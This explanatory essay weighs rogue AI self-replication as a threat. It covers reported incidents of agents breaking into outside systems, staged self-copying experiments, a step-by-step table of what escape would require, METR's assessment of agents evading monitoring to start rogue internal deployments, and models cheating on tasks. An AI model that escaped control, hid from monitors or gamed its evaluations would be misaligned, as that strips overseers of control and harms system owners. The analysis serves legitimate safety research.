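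As of mid-October, there is no public evidence that these agents copied their weights to outside machines or paid for any compute, so the incident falls short of full escape. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to agents it was running itself, and rogue agents on a stranger's server would presumably be harder to trace. Hundreds of agents coordinated during the incident, and none of the replication experiments above tested coordination at anything near that scale.

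Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the models already had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise. These cases are poor evidence that models would choose to break into real systems, although they are good evidence that models can.

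After finding a fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The search covered many tests that had nothing to do with hacking, so the risk can't be calculated as four in 481 million. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so the search depended partly on a model from the family under investigation.

### The evidence for each link

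| Link in the chain | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A capable model runs outside its developer's control | Developers publish open weights; models have copied out their own weights only in controlled tests | Already happens through publication |
| An agent starts replicating without instructions | Pan and colleagues observed it in a staged shutdown scenario | Seen only in staged situations |
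| It earns enough to pay for compute | An Alibaba-linked agent mined cryptocurrency, according to Live Science | **Untested** as a way of covering costs |
| It rents compute and passes identity checks | Models could use providers' websites but struggled with the checks in RepliBench | Partly tested, with weak results |
| It finds suitable machines to hijack | Palisade's researchers named the targets | **Untested** on the open internet |
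| It breaks into a machine | OpenAI and Claude models broke into real organisations' systems | Has happened outside the laboratory |
| It installs a working copy of itself | A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did so in 33% of Palisade's runs | Demonstrated on undefended machines |
| The copy makes further copies | Palisade's chain of three successive copies | Demonstrated on undefended machines |
| The copies survive efforts to remove them | Models had trouble keeping access to machines in RepliBench | **Untested** against active defenders |
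| The population grows faster than people shut it down | None | **Untested** |

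## How much does rogue replication matter compared with other ways of losing control?

Nobody has tested whether a population of rogue agents could survive and grow, so the dispute over how much rogue replication matters is mostly about what would happen if one did. Some researchers think people could then lose control gradually and permanently. Others think that agents barely surviving on rented servers would matter much less than the far larger number that companies deploy deliberately.

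### The point of no return

Segerie (2024), in *Here is a little Q&A*, argues that rogue replication should be a high priority. He imagines that someone publishes or leaks a model that can pay for itself, copy itself and adapt to avoid detection. Like Gruetzemacher, he thinks dormant copies could start spreading again after a crackdown. He adds that governments couldn't shut down the internet for long, because the deliveries that feed cities depend on it.

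Up to this point, the agents are only very hard to get rid of, and Segerie compares them to an endemic virus. The loss of control comes from selection for survival, which he and Grey also describe. Once selection had shaped the agents' goals as well as their abilities, they would compete with people for energy and space.

He puts the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60%, but only if agents can hide and resist shutdown. He expects early versions to be "very dumb" and possibly stoppable. An agent that can resist shutdown has already overcome one of the main obstacles in the scenario, so the overall risk from this route is lower than 60%. Someone who accepts his estimate but sees only a 10% chance of such agents getting loose would put that risk at 6%.

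Segerie is most uncertain about whether a convincing warning will come first. Clumsy, visible rogue agents could provide one, and companies and governments might improve their defences while the agents were still weak. But people might also get used to these agents, as they did to spam.

### How quickly selection would work

The speed of selection depends on how large an advantage a change gives. Let h be the daily rate at which defenders shut down ordinary copies, and h′ the rate for copies with a change that makes them harder to find. If all copies replicate equally fast, the ratio of changed to ordinary copies after t days is

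starting ratio × e^((h − h′)t)

Suppose ordinary copies last 14 days on average and 1% of the population has the change. These numbers are invented, like those in the growth model. Changed copies that last 10% longer would take almost two years to become half the population, while copies that last twice as long would take about four months. Incomplete crackdowns could therefore favour the agents that are hardest to find, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

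However, the calculation assumes that some copies already have a useful change. Most random changes to a program or a model do nothing or break it, so agents would probably have to improve themselves on purpose. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who replied to Segerie's post, considers evolution very slow compared with deliberate design. Segerie agreed, and he expects much of the improvement to come from the open-source community, which shrinks models and makes them run on scattered machines for its own use.

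Selection by people also differs from selection in the wild, where any animal that survives can breed. A farmer doesn't breed from a bull that attacks him. Similarly, as long as developers and customers decide which models to keep, they are likely to discard one that visibly resists shutdown. Segerie's claim that natural selection favours AIs over humans is therefore too broad for AI in general. It is more plausible for agents that have already escaped, because nobody decides which of those to keep.

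### Life at the fringes

In the same thread, Ngo argued that rogue replication is not a very compelling threat model. Rogue agents would live at the fringes of society and constantly have to fight off people's attempts to find them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories with far less compute. If they grew large enough to spend a lot of money, they would also have to fool the police.

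Ngo thought that a superintelligence could do all this, but that the threat was overrated for models around or slightly above human level. Meanwhile, people would be deploying millions of other models, including on sensitive work such as AI research. Some of these might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. He compared worrying about rogue agents to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China race to build something far more destructive than nuclear weapons.

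Ngo also reported that "Paul" (he gives no surname) regretted how much people had come to treat ARA as a threat model rather than a benchmark. This second-hand remark helps explain how the idea spread, but it tells us little about whether the scenario is dangerous.

Other commenters accepted part of his argument. Hjalmar Wijk thought it might be quite hard to shut down every rogue agent, because GPUs are scattered around the world and many are untracked. But he agreed that people could limit the agents' scale, and he would be surprised if the agents could compete with companies that had many more GPUs. If agents had 1% of a laboratory's compute, they would need more than eight years to do as much computing as the laboratory does in a month.

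Ryan Greenblatt was more worried about what would happen if people decided to slow AI development, because rogue agents wouldn't observe the slowdown and might overtake the laboratories. He guessed that powerful rogue AIs could make a serious slowdown attempt 20% less likely to work. Ngo answered that a world able to pause AI development could also easily limit rogue agents. Greenblatt thought this was probably true, at perhaps 60%, but that wasn't certain enough to reassure him. The exchange is more relevant now than in 2024, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace in September 2026.

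Ngo's point about keeping pace applies mainly to agents that do their own research. Rogue agents could instead download each new open-weight model and stay some months behind the frontier without training anything. This would be especially easy for the agents that eggsyntax describes, because their distinguishing features are in text files rather than weights. Agents also don't need to match the labs to commit fraud or extortion.

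Segerie doubted that people would try to stop every rogue agent, because many would find autonomous agents useful and rules against harmful ones could also burden legitimate developers. This seems plausible for agents that pay their bills and harm nobody, but less plausible for a population large enough to threaten human control.

Ngo's comparison with agents deployed on purpose is more convincing, because those agents don't have to escape, find money or hide from cloud providers before they can reach something important.

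### Agents inside AI companies

Some of the most sensitive deployments are inside AI companies. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that causing a catastrophe takes a lot of work, which gives overseers many chances to notice, but starting a rogue deployment may take very little. Once that deployment is running, the agent can do the rest of the work with far fewer constraints.

A rogue internal deployment may be harder to prevent than the theft of weights. A developer can limit how much data leaves the data centre, but an internal deployment doesn't need to send the weights anywhere. It is easier to stop once it has started, though shutting down a data centre is expensive. In a later review of his post, Shlegeris wrote that internal deployments are probably more important than self-exfiltration for people trying to reduce the risks of companies' internal use of AI.

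This comparison doesn't cover open-weight models. Upload limits don't stop agents from using those models, because nobody has to steal published weights. But an internal agent might run on a company's newest unreleased model and have access to the computers and code that engineers use to develop the next one.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed this danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

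A model could have a motive to acquire compute without wanting to escape. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), training rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem, and extra compute can help them do this. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one programming task when METR made the task hard enough. Selection by people can therefore produce unwanted behaviour too, if those people can't tell cheating from success.

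The agents were much weaker at the judgement needed to stay hidden. METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic, looking for ways a hostile Claude could start a rogue deployment. He assembled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for evading the company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. He estimated that Anthropic would catch a model taking rogue actions within days, or at most weeks.

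Rogue agents outside a company would need similar judgement, and they would also have to earn money. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.7, with $5,000 and four days of internet access, made $0 across four runs. This is the closest thing to a public measurement of r, the hourly income in the growth model. Four runs are too few to show that no agent could support itself, and a business might need more than four days to start earning. But the result fits other evidence of poor commercial judgement. An AI running a shop for Andon Labs ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise.

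METR's assessment has limits, most of which METR acknowledges. Companies could withdraw from it without outsiders knowing and could redact non-public information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly supported nor particularly relevant. The findings describe models from February and March 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

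The July attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was running itself, so it was closer to the problem of controlling internal agents than to rogue replication. Internal deployment looks like the more urgent concern for a company with a leading model, because its agents already have compute and valuable access. Governments have more reason to worry about replication, since no company can recall an open-weight model.

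### Changes to company safety rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given autonomous replication a smaller role in their safety rules, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a model needs stricter safeguards, originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for a level of protection called ASL-3. In version 2.0 (2024), Anthropic made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3. In version 3.0 (2026), Anthropic removed replication from the ASL-3 capability thresholds.

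OpenAI made a similar change in 2025, when the second version of its Preparedness Framework moved autonomous replication from a tracked category to a research category. The ability therefore no longer determines whether the company can release a model. Pan and colleagues' claim that leading companies place self-replication at the highest risk level is no longer true of these two companies.

The companies made these changes while agents were getting better at replication, so the changes are poor evidence that models can't replicate. The changes are consistent with Ngo's view that ARA is a low bar, which a model might pass without being able to cause a catastrophe. But companies write these rules for themselves and benefit from fewer reasons to delay a release, so their ranking is weak evidence that the risk is small.

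### The debate in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, he said, as quoted in NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months*. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he also rejected the idea that the attack was just one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

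Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, described something closer to rogue replication in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*. In his scenario, an agent could find a way to run on a cloud provider's machines, where its developer couldn't turn it off. It might pay for the service itself, or the people paying might not know it was there. It could then spread by hacking more hardware or by obtaining money such as Bitcoin. This route is coherent, but it depends on passing identity checks, making money or staying hidden, and agents have so far done all three badly in tests.

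Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that their test environments had extremely lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, also attributed the Hugging Face attack to negligence rather than to a super-capable AI going rogue.

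Their explanation is compatible with Amodei's warning. If a leading AI company can run agents in a badly secured environment, other companies presumably can too, and agents that behave as their training encourages can still break into a stranger's servers. But the explanation weakens the link to replication. If the agents mainly wanted to understand the evaluation's scorer, as METR thought, a copy on an outside server would have little reason to spend months paying rent and making more copies.

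Misra also argues, in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, that the internet's diversity protects it, because it has no central switch and no single operating system to compromise. This is a good argument against a takeover of the whole internet, but it is less reassuring about rogue replication. Agents need only the machines they can rent or break into, and the lack of a central switch also makes them harder to remove. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that a larger incident could be a disaster without affecting the whole internet.

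John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that a takeover is unlikely anytime soon because the best current models need massive data centres to run. He would take the fear more seriously if there were evidence that such models could replicate on other systems. Palisade had demonstrated replication in May, but with much smaller models.

Greenblatt's rough estimate in the 2024 thread suggests that one copy of a very large model could run on much less than a data centre. If its compressed weights took up 5 terabytes, it would need 8 to 12 servers with eight H100s each, or 64 to 96 GPUs. Renting these at the prices above would cost about $160–384 an hour, which several agents sharing the model could split.
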